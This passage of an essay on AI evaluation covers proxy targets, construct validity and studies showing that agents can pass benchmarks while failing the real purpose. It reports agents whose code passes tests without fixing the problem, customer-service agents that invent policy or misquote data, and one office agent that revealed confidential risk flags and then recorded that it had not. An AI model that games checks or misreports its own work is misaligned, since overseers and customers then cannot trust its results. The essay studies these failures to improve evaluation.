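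The first premise is true by definition, but the second has exceptions. A chess program that wins has achieved what its makers wanted, so winning is not a proxy for another goal. But most tasks that people want to automate are more like handling refunds, where the shop wants satisfied customers but measures success by database entries.

The third premise is only that targets can disagree. Suppose agent A gets the refund right in 95% of runs but skips the identity check in 10%, while agent B gets it right in 90% and skips the check in 1%. Agent A is better at completing the task, but agent B is better at following the rules. Sometimes every plausible target gives the same ranking and the choice between them matters less, so it is worth scoring systems against several targets before arguing about which target is best.

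CarCorp is part of the evidence for the fourth premise. Passi and Barocas think it far from obvious which version of the company's task is fairer. If the company had predicted dealers' decisions, it would have matched each person with the dealer most likely to lend to them, and almost everyone would have had some chance of a loan. With the cut-off at 500, people below it might never have reached a dealer. But a model trained on dealers' past decisions would also have copied their biases, while the cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook.

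One account describes how American universities use predictions to award financial aid. A university can give one poor student a full scholarship of $20,000 a year, or it can split the money into four discounts for richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. The richer students pay the rest of their fees, which brings in an extra $240,000 over four years. A model that accurately predicts which discounts will work meets the university's target, but it also helps move aid from poor students to rich ones.

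A target can disadvantage a group in less obvious ways too. The quality it captures may be unevenly distributed across groups, harder to predict for some people than for others, or recorded less accurately for some groups. Inaccurate records are the hardest of these problems to detect. Police forces record arrests rather than crimes, and they arrest members of some groups more readily. If a developer trains and tests a model on arrest records, the model can reproduce this bias and still score well, because the reference answers contain the same bias.

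At CarCorp, the available data and the cost of buying more drove most of the decisions, and nobody explicitly debated the ethics of those decisions. None of this implies that developers usually choose bad targets or act in bad faith. The case suggests that a review at the start of a project is not enough, since the team changed its target twice after the work had begun.

### Do research benchmarks need a purpose?

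A researcher might object that this argument applies only to products. Someone who invents a new learning method wants to know whether it beats the old one, and any sufficiently difficult test is enough for that, even if nobody needs the task done.

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh et al., 2022) distinguishes learner-centric evaluation, which assesses a learning method by the models it produces, from application-centric evaluation, which assesses how a particular model will work among the people and other technology around it. The paper compares the question "Is this a good model?" to "Is this a good glass?", whose answer depends on whether the glass is for a toddler or for a boss who is coming to dinner.

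The objection is right that a learner-centric evaluation needs no customer, but such an evaluation can still fail at its purpose, which is to tell better learning methods from worse ones. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) concerns benchmarks such as ALFWorld, in which agents do household chores in a simulated home. Researchers use the success rates to decide which training methods to adopt. But some of these benchmarks list the possible actions for the agent or put objects in predictable places, so an agent may succeed without much skill at exploring. The paper recommends publishing, next to every success rate, the score of a fixed script that doesn't respond to what happens. If the script does nearly as well as the agents, the benchmark is a poor way to compare learning methods, even for pure research.

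A bigger problem is that people use learner-centric results to make decisions about applications. Hutchinson and colleagues examined 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language technology and computer vision. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data drawn from the same source as the training data. Only 31 reported whether differences were statistically significant, and 26 gave error bars. Testing on data from the same source can reasonably show whether a method generalises from examples, but it is much weaker evidence of how a model will perform when customers' messages differ from the test data.

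To get from "this model is accurate" to "this model is fit for use", Hutchinson and colleagues argue, a person has to make six assumptions:

- Only consequences matter, so it is irrelevant how the developer obtained the data.
- The model's surroundings come down to its inputs and the right answers.
- Once the model has made a prediction, the input no longer matters, so there is no need to ask whose cases it got wrong.
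- Effects on different people fit on a single numerical scale.
- All errors are equally bad.
- The test data resemble what the model will encounter in use.

Careful evaluators often drop one or two of these assumptions and keep the rest. For instance, an evaluator who tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar data drops the last assumption, but may still count every error as equal. Some are hard to avoid, and Hutchinson and colleagues ask only that evaluators acknowledge and examine the ones they make.

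### Construct validity and its kinds

Anyone evaluating a learning method or an application has to show that the score measures what they say it measures. Social scientists have dealt with this problem for decades because they study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and social class. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought social scientists' methods to the study of AI in *Measurement and Fairness*.

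A measure is reliable if repeated measurements of an unchanged thing give similar results. Many American school districts have used statistical models that rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. One experienced teacher in New York scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the scores were probably measuring something else. Random errors like these reduce reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, explains that systematic errors reduce validity. A measure with systematic errors can be perfectly reliable and still be wrong in the same way every time.

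Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven kinds. Most of the examples below use income as a proxy for socioeconomic status.

| Kind of validity | What the evaluator asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A chief executive scores higher than a barista |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | A wealthy artist with a low income scores too low |
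| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher got a low score from a statistical model but excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other construct by mistake? | If the scores matched gender perfectly, they would be measuring gender |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | The scores should say something about what people buy |
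| Hypothesis | Do the results fit what researchers already know? | People with lower scores should tend to have worse health |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the results? | Teachers whose jobs depend on test scores "teach to the test" |

To assess content validity, an evaluator asks whether people disagree about what the construct means, whether the measure includes the right components, and whether it combines them correctly.

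The answers are a matter of degree, and some of these checks are much weaker than others. A measure that lacks face validity is probably bad, but plenty of bad measures look plausible. Agreement with another measure is reassuring only if the other measure is sound. Two tools that both use arrests to estimate a person's risk of committing another crime will tend to agree, and both will miss crimes that led to no arrest.

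Consequential validity differs from the other types of validity because it concerns the effects of using a measure. Jacobs and Wallach follow the psychologist Samuel Messick, who held that these effects are fundamental to a measure's validity because measures shape how people understand the thing they measure. However, a measurement of someone's standing height is no less accurate when a designer uses it to plan a kitchen counter that the person cannot reach from a wheelchair. Readers who reject Messick's view can still accept Jacobs and Wallach's practical conclusion that people should not use a measure where its consequences would compromise values they want to uphold.

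Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply these ideas to generative AI. They advise evaluators to define a concept before deciding how to measure it. Suppose a team wants to count demeaning statements about social groups in a chatbot's answers. If the team first lists the kinds of statement it will count, people with disabilities can point out that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational". They would find it much harder to notice that gap in scoring software. Wallach and colleagues find that AI researchers often skip the defining step. Two popular stereotype benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, define a stereotype so loosely that the paid workers who helped build them had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation counts.

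Some developers told Wallach and colleagues that current evaluations "kind of work" and that everyone uses them. The researchers reply that this is no longer enough now that people use AI systems in so many settings. Evidence that evaluations designed their way better predict real-world results would strengthen this reply, but their position paper offers none. They also concede that better measurement will not necessarily improve how companies develop and use AI.

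The test environment can also produce some of the behaviour that evaluators attribute to an agent. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) describes this problem in simulated markets where language models play both buyers and sellers. Similarly, if a language model plays the refund agent's customer and gives up after one refusal, the agent will seem better at resolving disputes than it is.

Validity also matters when a benchmark is meant to measure a general ability. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested language models on tasks in invented languages. The tasks were difficult for the models, although one of the models had scored 95.3% on HellaSwag, a benchmark of common sense. The paper attributes this contrast to weak construct validity in at least some established benchmarks, many of which do not show that success requires the ability they are meant to measure. That explanation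 is plausible, but the contrast alone doesn't prove that HellaSwag is a bad test, because working in an invented language may be a different skill from common sense.

### Health-care cost as a proxy for medical need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) shows how much can depend on a proxy. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find suitable patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they could see its inputs, outputs and target.

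The programme was meant to help the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assumed these were the patients with the greatest need for care, and the manufacturer used the next year's total medical spending as a proxy for need. The software predicted this spending from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

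The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using records from 2013 to 2015. The software was close to unbiased by the manufacturer's target. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

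Spending depends on a person's access to care as well as on illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients, so an accurate prediction of spending underestimated how ill Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including the difficulty of getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, though they could not determine from their data how much each contributed.

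To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different target, and tested them on patients left out of the training data. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

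| Target of the model | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model ranks first when judged by its own target, so the numbers alone are not enough to determine which is best. The models differ fairly little in accuracy, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last. This is good evidence for the third and fourth premises of the argument above.

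Obermeyer and colleagues accept, up to a point, that cost is a reasonable target because the programme was also meant to save money. But such programmes save money mostly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. Avoidable costs would therefore have been a better target even for saving money, and would have put more Black patients in the top group.

A count of chronic conditions is only a proxy too. It gives a mild condition the same weight as a severe one, and it probably misses illnesses in people who rarely see a doctor. The laboratory results are therefore valuable, because they supported the same conclusion. The study measured who would get a place but did not estimate how much patients lost by missing out.

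Jacobs and Wallach use this case to illustrate several kinds of validity. Spending lacked content validity because it reflects access to care, and it lacked predictive validity because patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. The usual check, which compares predicted costs with actual costs, could not have revealed either failure.

Human review did not fix the problem. Doctors had the final say over many patients, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black, barely more than the 18.3% the researchers would have expected if patients had been picked at random within each band of scores. Changing the target helped much more. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to change only the target, using one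 that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

### What 445 language-model benchmarks measure

The hospital software had one target, which outsiders could compare with patients' health. Creators of language model benchmarks often claim to measure something vaguer, such as reasoning or harmlessness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews how well they justify these claims.

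The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, published from 2018 or 2020, depending on the conference, through 2024. A search for words such as "benchmark" and "language model" in titles and abstracts left 2,189. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts chose 445 for review. One expert read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its creators drew.

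Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, meaning that the concept has many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about two in five benchmarks had an uncontested definition. A contested definition is still better than none, because readers can see what they are disagreeing about.

The tasks often differed from real use. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 40.7% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. Items came entirely from easily available data in 12.3% of the benchmarks and partly from such data in another 27.0%. Convenient items can be unrepresentative in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so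 a model's score on it is weak evidence of how the model handles larger numbers.

Several problems with scoring recurred:

- Exact matching, which gives credit only for an answer identical to the reference, contributed to the score in 81.3% of benchmarks and was the only method in 40.7%. It works badly for open-ended questions.
- In 21.1% of benchmarks, the model had to answer in a structured format such as JSON, a standard layout for data. A model that knows the answer but gets the layout wrong can lose the point.
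- Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so a rival's 75% may be down to luck.

Just over half of the papers, 53.4%, gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark creators should define what they are measuring, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check whether test items have leaked into training data, use statistics to compare models, analyse models' errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues turned these recommendations into a checklist and suggest that creators publish their answers and explain any item they skip. As with the conference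 checklists discussed earlier, the checklist's usefulness will depend largely on whether people read the explanations.

Bean and colleagues apply their recommendations to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its creators wrote new problems, noted that arithmetic slips could distort the results, and reported how much scores varied between runs. However, they did not analyse the models' errors, and later researchers found that models did markedly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but that people who treat it as a measure of logical reasoning need to explain the connection.

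The review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some influential ones, and covers nothing after 2024. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The reviewers judged how creators designed and justified their benchmarks, but did not test whether the scores predict anything. A benchmark whose creators never defined what it measures might still be a good guide to how useful a model is, but its users would have to check that themselves.

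## When a system passes the test but fails the purpose

Researchers can test whether a benchmark's scores predict anything by re-evaluating work it has already scored against a fuller standard. They have done this for software, customer service, office work and medical advice.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. An agent receives a description of the problem and the project's code, and writes a change to fix it. An automated grader runs tests on the changed code, and the agent succeeds if they pass. In a real project, a maintainer, someone who looks after the project, would then decide whether to merge the change.

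In March 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a study in which four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models. Of these changes, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They reviewed the changes much as they would at work, but could not run the projects' own checks. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents.

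Careful reviewers can disagree about the same code, so a rejected change is not always a bad one. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers would merge a model's changes for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 50%, meaning its work was accepted half as often as the human-written work.

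The adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader's scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The 68% baseline comes from a sample of only 47, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars don't include. Even with a baseline of 55%, the gap would be more than 15 points.

The maintainers rejected changes because the code was poor (wordy, for instance, or at odds with the project's conventions), because it broke something else, or because it did not fix the problem. If a change passes the tests without fixing the problem, the tests were too weak to check what they were meant to check. But if a change works and is only untidy, the tests were adequate, and the maintainer is applying a further requirement, that other people can look after the code. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed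 many more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more cases in which its changes passed without properly fixing the problem. Claude 4.5 Sonnet later improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. Someone who needs a quick fix for private use can therefore rely on the benchmark score more than someone who runs a large project.

METR warns against treating the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the reviewer's comments, whereas a human developer would revise the change and resubmit it. Better instructions might have prevented many of the quality complaints. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and current models may do better. METR also found that maintainer acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. It considers this weak evidence, and the difference is no longer statistically significant when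 only the leading models of each period are compared.

Tests can also be too strict. METR's maintainers looked at a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the grader had rejected a valid solution to only one problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that found many more faults in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had recommended to replace SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these under a researcher's supervision, and five software engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, and the engineers 249. OpenAI concludes that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

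Some of the broken tasks reject correct solutions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that loads a file without specifying the function's name, while the hidden tests look for one called "read_input". An agent that chooses another name fails, even if its code works. This happens because the benchmark takes its tests from real projects, where a developer wrote them to check one particular change. Other tasks have tests that cover so little of the requested feature that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents considered it the main problem in 4.1%.

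These errors do not simply cancel out. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80% must be passing some broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses at unstated requirements or solutions it saw in training. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in how people read these scores, but its audit gives reasons to distrust passes as well as failures. The true share of broken tasks may be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

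### Checking how an agent reached its result

τ-bench is a customer-service benchmark that checks the final state of the database. The agent works for an airline or an online shop, with a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records, and another language model plays the customer. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on it, with four trials per task, then examined the complete transcripts with a method they call procedure-aware evaluation.

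The method sorts an agent's actions into reading a record, changing a record and telling the customer something. It also tracks the information available to the agent: the policy, the data its tools returned and the conversation so far. A judge, here GPT-5, then makes four comparisons to assess the agent's integrity. The failures in the table come from the airline runs.

| Check | What the judge compares | A failure |
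|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | What the agent did, and the policy | It cancelled a booking for a reason the policy does not accept |
| Policy faithfulness | What the agent said about the policy, and the policy | It invented a 48-hour window for free cancellation |
| Execution consistency | What the agent said it did or would do, and what it did | It agreed to transfer the customer to a person and never did |
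| Data faithfulness | The facts the agent gave the customer, and the data it had retrieved | It quoted a total of $282 when the data implied $542 |

The judge also checks whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and whether it answered every direct question. Each of the six checks yields 1 or 0, as does the benchmark's own verdict. Cao and colleagues multiply these seven numbers, so a run counts as a success only if it passes the benchmark and all six checks.

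In one airline run, a customer asked Kimi-K2-Thinking to move his trip to the following day on the cheapest economy ticket. The agent booked the right flights, leaving the database correct, and the benchmark gave it a 1. But the agent told the customer that the second flight left at 5:00 PM, when the flight data showed 23:00 (0 for data faithfulness). It also offered to pay his refund as a travel certificate, which the policy rules out (0 for policy faithfulness). When the system rejected the certificate, the agent switched to his gift card without asking him (0 for policy compliance). The product of the scores is 1 × 0 × 0 × 0 × … = 0.

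Cao and colleagues found that between 27% and 78% of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain.

| Model | Domain | Success rate on τ-bench | Success rate with all checks | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
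| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

A shop choosing between Kimi and Mistral would pick Mistral based on the benchmark's success rate, but Kimi once the extra checks were included. The checks lower consistency even more. GPT-5 completed 58% of the retail tasks in all four trials, but only 24% when every trial also had to pass every check, and no other result under that stricter requirement was higher.

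These figures depend on a language model's judgement. Cao and colleagues checked 150 of the errors that GPT-5 reported and confirmed 89% of them. They also read all 131 airline runs that it had classed as corrupt successes and agreed in about 94% of cases. The judge's mistakes included treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different claims. These checks measure the judge's precision but not its recall, because nobody systematically reread the runs it had passed. If it missed violations, the true share of corrupt successes is higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs along with those of competing models, and checking precision cannot show whether it was more lenient with itself.

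The rule that one failure disqualifies a run is harsh. When Kimi told a customer that basic economy tickets cannot be modified, but left out an exception for cabin upgrades, the omission counted as much as a wrong departure time. Cao and colleagues accept this criticism and suggest weighting violations by risk. Until someone does, the 27% to 78% range is best read as the share of successes with at least one fault, serious or minor.

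Reading the transcripts also revealed mistakes in the benchmark. In one task, a customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel or change her ticket, which the policy did not allow. GPT-5 correctly refused and offered her a new booking, which she accepted. The simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. The database stayed the same, and τ-bench recorded a success. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, τ-bench would have recorded a failure, because the task's designer had not thought of that solution.

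In *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue that a correct answer can hide skipped steps and invented tool use. Their small study of 20 research questions shows that a system can follow the recommended steps and get the wrong answer, or miss a step and get the right one. On a question about the points scored by older drivers in a Formula 1 race, GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 for following the steps but got the answer wrong. GPT-4.1 got it right but scored 84, because it added up the points without the code tool that the checklist required.

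The marks GPT-4.1 lost seem unimportant, since the sum was correct and nobody was worse off. A misquoted departure time, however, harms the customer even though the booking is right. An identity check matters even when the customer is honest, because the shop cannot know in advance which customers are. Procedural checks are therefore most valuable when the rule protects someone the outcome measure leaves out, or guards against a harm that is rare in any single run.

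### Data leaks in routine office work

The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, two government-backed bodies that test AI systems, reached a similar result with a different method in June 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, tested three unnamed models on 12 ordinary office tasks in which nobody was trying to steal anything. In one task, the agent had to schedule a meeting with another company and email everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting included a reminder to consider suing the other company, and the agent was supposed to share that reminder only with colleagues.

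For each task, the institutes wrote between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and some for safe handling of data. They worded these as plain facts where they could, such as whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software). An agent that never sends the email cannot leak anything in it, so the criterion about leaks counts as "not applicable" instead of as a pass. In the Korean institute's runs, 19% of one model's safety criteria on the Korean-designed tasks counted as not applicable.

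Each institute built its own test environment and ran every model ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs. The models met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria. But only 15.0% to 58.3% of runs met every criterion, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. Most failed runs had just a few faults.

These percentages cover all runs, not only the successful ones, so they are not directly comparable with those for τ-bench. The institutes' counts allow a closer comparison, because they show how many of the runs that met every correctness criterion fell short on safety. That share ranged from 0 to 71%. The model with no such runs on the Singapore-designed tasks had them about half the time on the Korean-designed ones, so safe results on one set of tasks are weak evidence of safety on another.

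In the starkest case, an impatient customer asked about a late laptop and pressed the agent for the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs, two models met every correctness criterion every time, but none of their runs was fully safe. The third model met every safety criterion and scored only slightly lower on correctness, so an agent could protect the data and still help the customer.

In another run, an agent noted that it must not tell a customer about the internal risk flags on their account. It then listed the flags in its message to the customer and recorded that it had not revealed them. An evaluator who read only the agent's report would have passed the agent.

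Narrow, factual criteria seem to help the automated judge. In a sample of about 10% of the runs, human reviewers agreed with it on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. These rates are higher than those Cao and colleagues report, though Cao and colleagues' reviewers checked only errors the judge had flagged, which is a harder test. The two institutes' scores still differed. On the Singapore-designed tasks, 58.3% of the best model's runs were fully correct and safe in Singapore's environment, compared with 35.0% in Korea's. Someone who sees only one of these figures could easily attribute an effect of the test environment to the model.

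### Medical advice with and without people

Both customer-service studies used language models as customers. A 2026 randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* suggests that this can hide a large problem. The trial, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* by Bean, Payne and colleagues, recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

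The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups consulted a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Participants then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

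When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was no better than the control group's rate.

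The transcripts help to locate the loss.

| Stage | Share of cases with a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| The model reads the whole scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| The model mentions one while talking with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| The participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants left out important information, as they did in their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. A larger part came from the models' replies and how participants used them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were poor at picking out the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the models advised one to seek emergency care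 and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The 94.9% figure was accurate, but it measured how well a model can interpret a description that doctors had written. A patient has to produce that description without knowing which symptoms matter. Doctors are trained to draw this information out of patients, and a test that supplies it in advance cannot show whether a model can do the same.

Medical exam questions and simulated users, two common kinds of benchmark, would not have predicted this result. Bean, Payne and colleagues selected 236 exam questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model got the scenario right. The researchers also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the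 time, far more often than real participants. Across scenarios, their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real participants, and their success at choosing a course of action was only weakly related. This is a reason to be cautious about the simulated customers in τ-bench and the joint test, although asking for a refund requires less knowledge than describing an illness.

The trial has limits too. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out a scenario and did not have the symptoms. A person with a real headache could answer follow-up questions that the written scenario did not cover, and would have a stronger reason to read the advice carefully. The conditions in the scenarios were also fairly common.

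The trial's biggest limitation is the age of the models. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now well behind the best available. In a University of Oxford press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, a doctor who helped lead the trial, said that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports this for 2024 models. The paper is more careful, and leaves open whether newer models' higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

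Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer models and members of the public. The closest newer study with real users is *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), in which 802 American adults used a chatbot in the Google Health app before seeing a doctor. Some got an agent that followed a set procedure, which included asking about their situation and helping them list questions, while the others got a chatbot based on the same language model with minimal instructions. Clinicians who did not know which was which judged 67.2% of the agent's sessions to be comprehensive preparation, compared with 50.6% of the plain chatbot's. Among patients who used the agent, 73.8% felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the plain chatbot.

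This fits the explanation from the earlier trial, since an agent that asked for the missing information did better with the same underlying model. But preparing for an appointment is easier and safer than deciding whether to make one. Every group in the study also used a chatbot, so the study cannot show that either version was better than an internet search.

Other recent studies tested newer systems without patients. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes 960 responses from OpenAI's health product, which launched in January 2026. In 52% of emergencies, the system recommended less urgent care than doctors considered necessary. Critics objected that the test forced the system to pick a lettered option and did not let it ask questions. When they gave five other recent models messages worded as a patient might write them, accuracy was 6.4 percentage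 points higher than in the exam format. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that GPT-5.5 did best of three models on questions about breathing problems, but that all three sometimes underestimated the urgency. These studies suggest that newer models still make dangerous mistakes, but they cannot show whether people now get more from the models' knowledge than they did in 2024.

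### Fixing the criteria without fixing the answer

Several of these failures happened because the designers of a test expected one solution and checked for it, so they rejected other good solutions or ignored faults that their check did not cover. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tries to avoid this by setting the success criteria in advance and leaving the answer open. It has 77 everyday tasks that agents carry out on the live internet, such as comparing products, planning trips and looking for a flat.

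At least three people prepare each task and agree on its criteria, of which there are 7.6 on average. They include needs that the user did not mention but would expect the agent to consider. For instance, a person moving from Florida to Minnesota needs advice about the cold. Each criterion then gets the kind of check that suits it. In a task about renting a studio flat:

- A program recalculates the monthly cost of each flat and checks it against the user's limit.
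- A language model opens the listing that the agent cited and checks whether it supports the stated rent and the date the flat is available.
- A language model with a rubric grades whether the recommendation is useful, taking the results of the other checks into account.

The rubric divides the work into components and describes what earns a 1, 3 or 5 on each. A task passes if the weighted average is at least 85% and no component scores below 3. A travel plan whose budget scores 2 therefore fails, even if most of the plan is excellent.

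This is more lenient than Cao and colleagues' rule, because a single failed check does not disqualify the work. Huang and colleagues made this choice because some findings, such as a cited page that fails to load, may hardly matter to the user. The drawback is that an agent can pass despite making an unsupported claim. That seems acceptable for a list of newsletter ideas, but a bank would probably want the stricter rule for payments.

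Huang and colleagues tested 23 combinations of models, settings and agent software. Of the 1,771 runs, 32.3% passed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest pass rate, each completing 42 of the 77 tasks (54.55%). With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so their lead over the next models, at 49.35%, could be luck. The researchers also reran any attempt that crashed or ran out of time until they had a complete one, which makes the agents look more dependable than they would be in daily use.

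A simpler test would often miss the failures. In research tasks, the most common fault among four high-scoring systems was claiming more than the cited page supported. When asked how to grow a bookshop's newsletter, Claude Opus 5.5 suggested rewarding referrals with anything from a public thank-you to store credit, but its source mentioned only the thank-you. In another task, a user wanted a quick look at the market before buying a cabin to rent out to holidaymakers. GPT-6 Sol studied the market but did not check whether local rules allow such rentals, and the plan would fail if they do not.

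Judging open-ended work is less certain than checking a database. Two people and the automated judge each scored 72 components. Kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.64 between the two people and 0.63 between people and the judge. The judge is therefore about as good as a second person, but people often differ over whether a component deserves a 3 or a 4. The judge did somewhat worse than people at checking claims against sources, with 0.71 compared with 0.81.

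Work that succeeds on the live internet can also become outdated. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same work 30 days later, the average fell from 69% to 61% because prices and other details on the cited pages had changed. EverydayBench scores should therefore be reported with a date, although three agents ranked in the same order in fresh runs a month apart.

Huang and colleagues define satisfactory completion by observable properties of the work and deliberately exclude user satisfaction. This makes the benchmark practical to run, but nobody who wanted a flat or a cabin took part in the scoring. A comparison of flats can score well for setting out the trade-offs clearly, but the score doesn't measure whether it helps people choose better flats. The medical trial could answer that kind of question only by recruiting people.

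## Value judgements inside evaluation metrics

Even after finding every fault in a system's work, an evaluator must decide how much each one counts. The choice of metric determines this, often without anyone discussing it. For a system that flags messages for a follow-up call, for example, accuracy gives a missed cry for help the same weight as an unnecessary phone call.

### Two systems with the same F1 score

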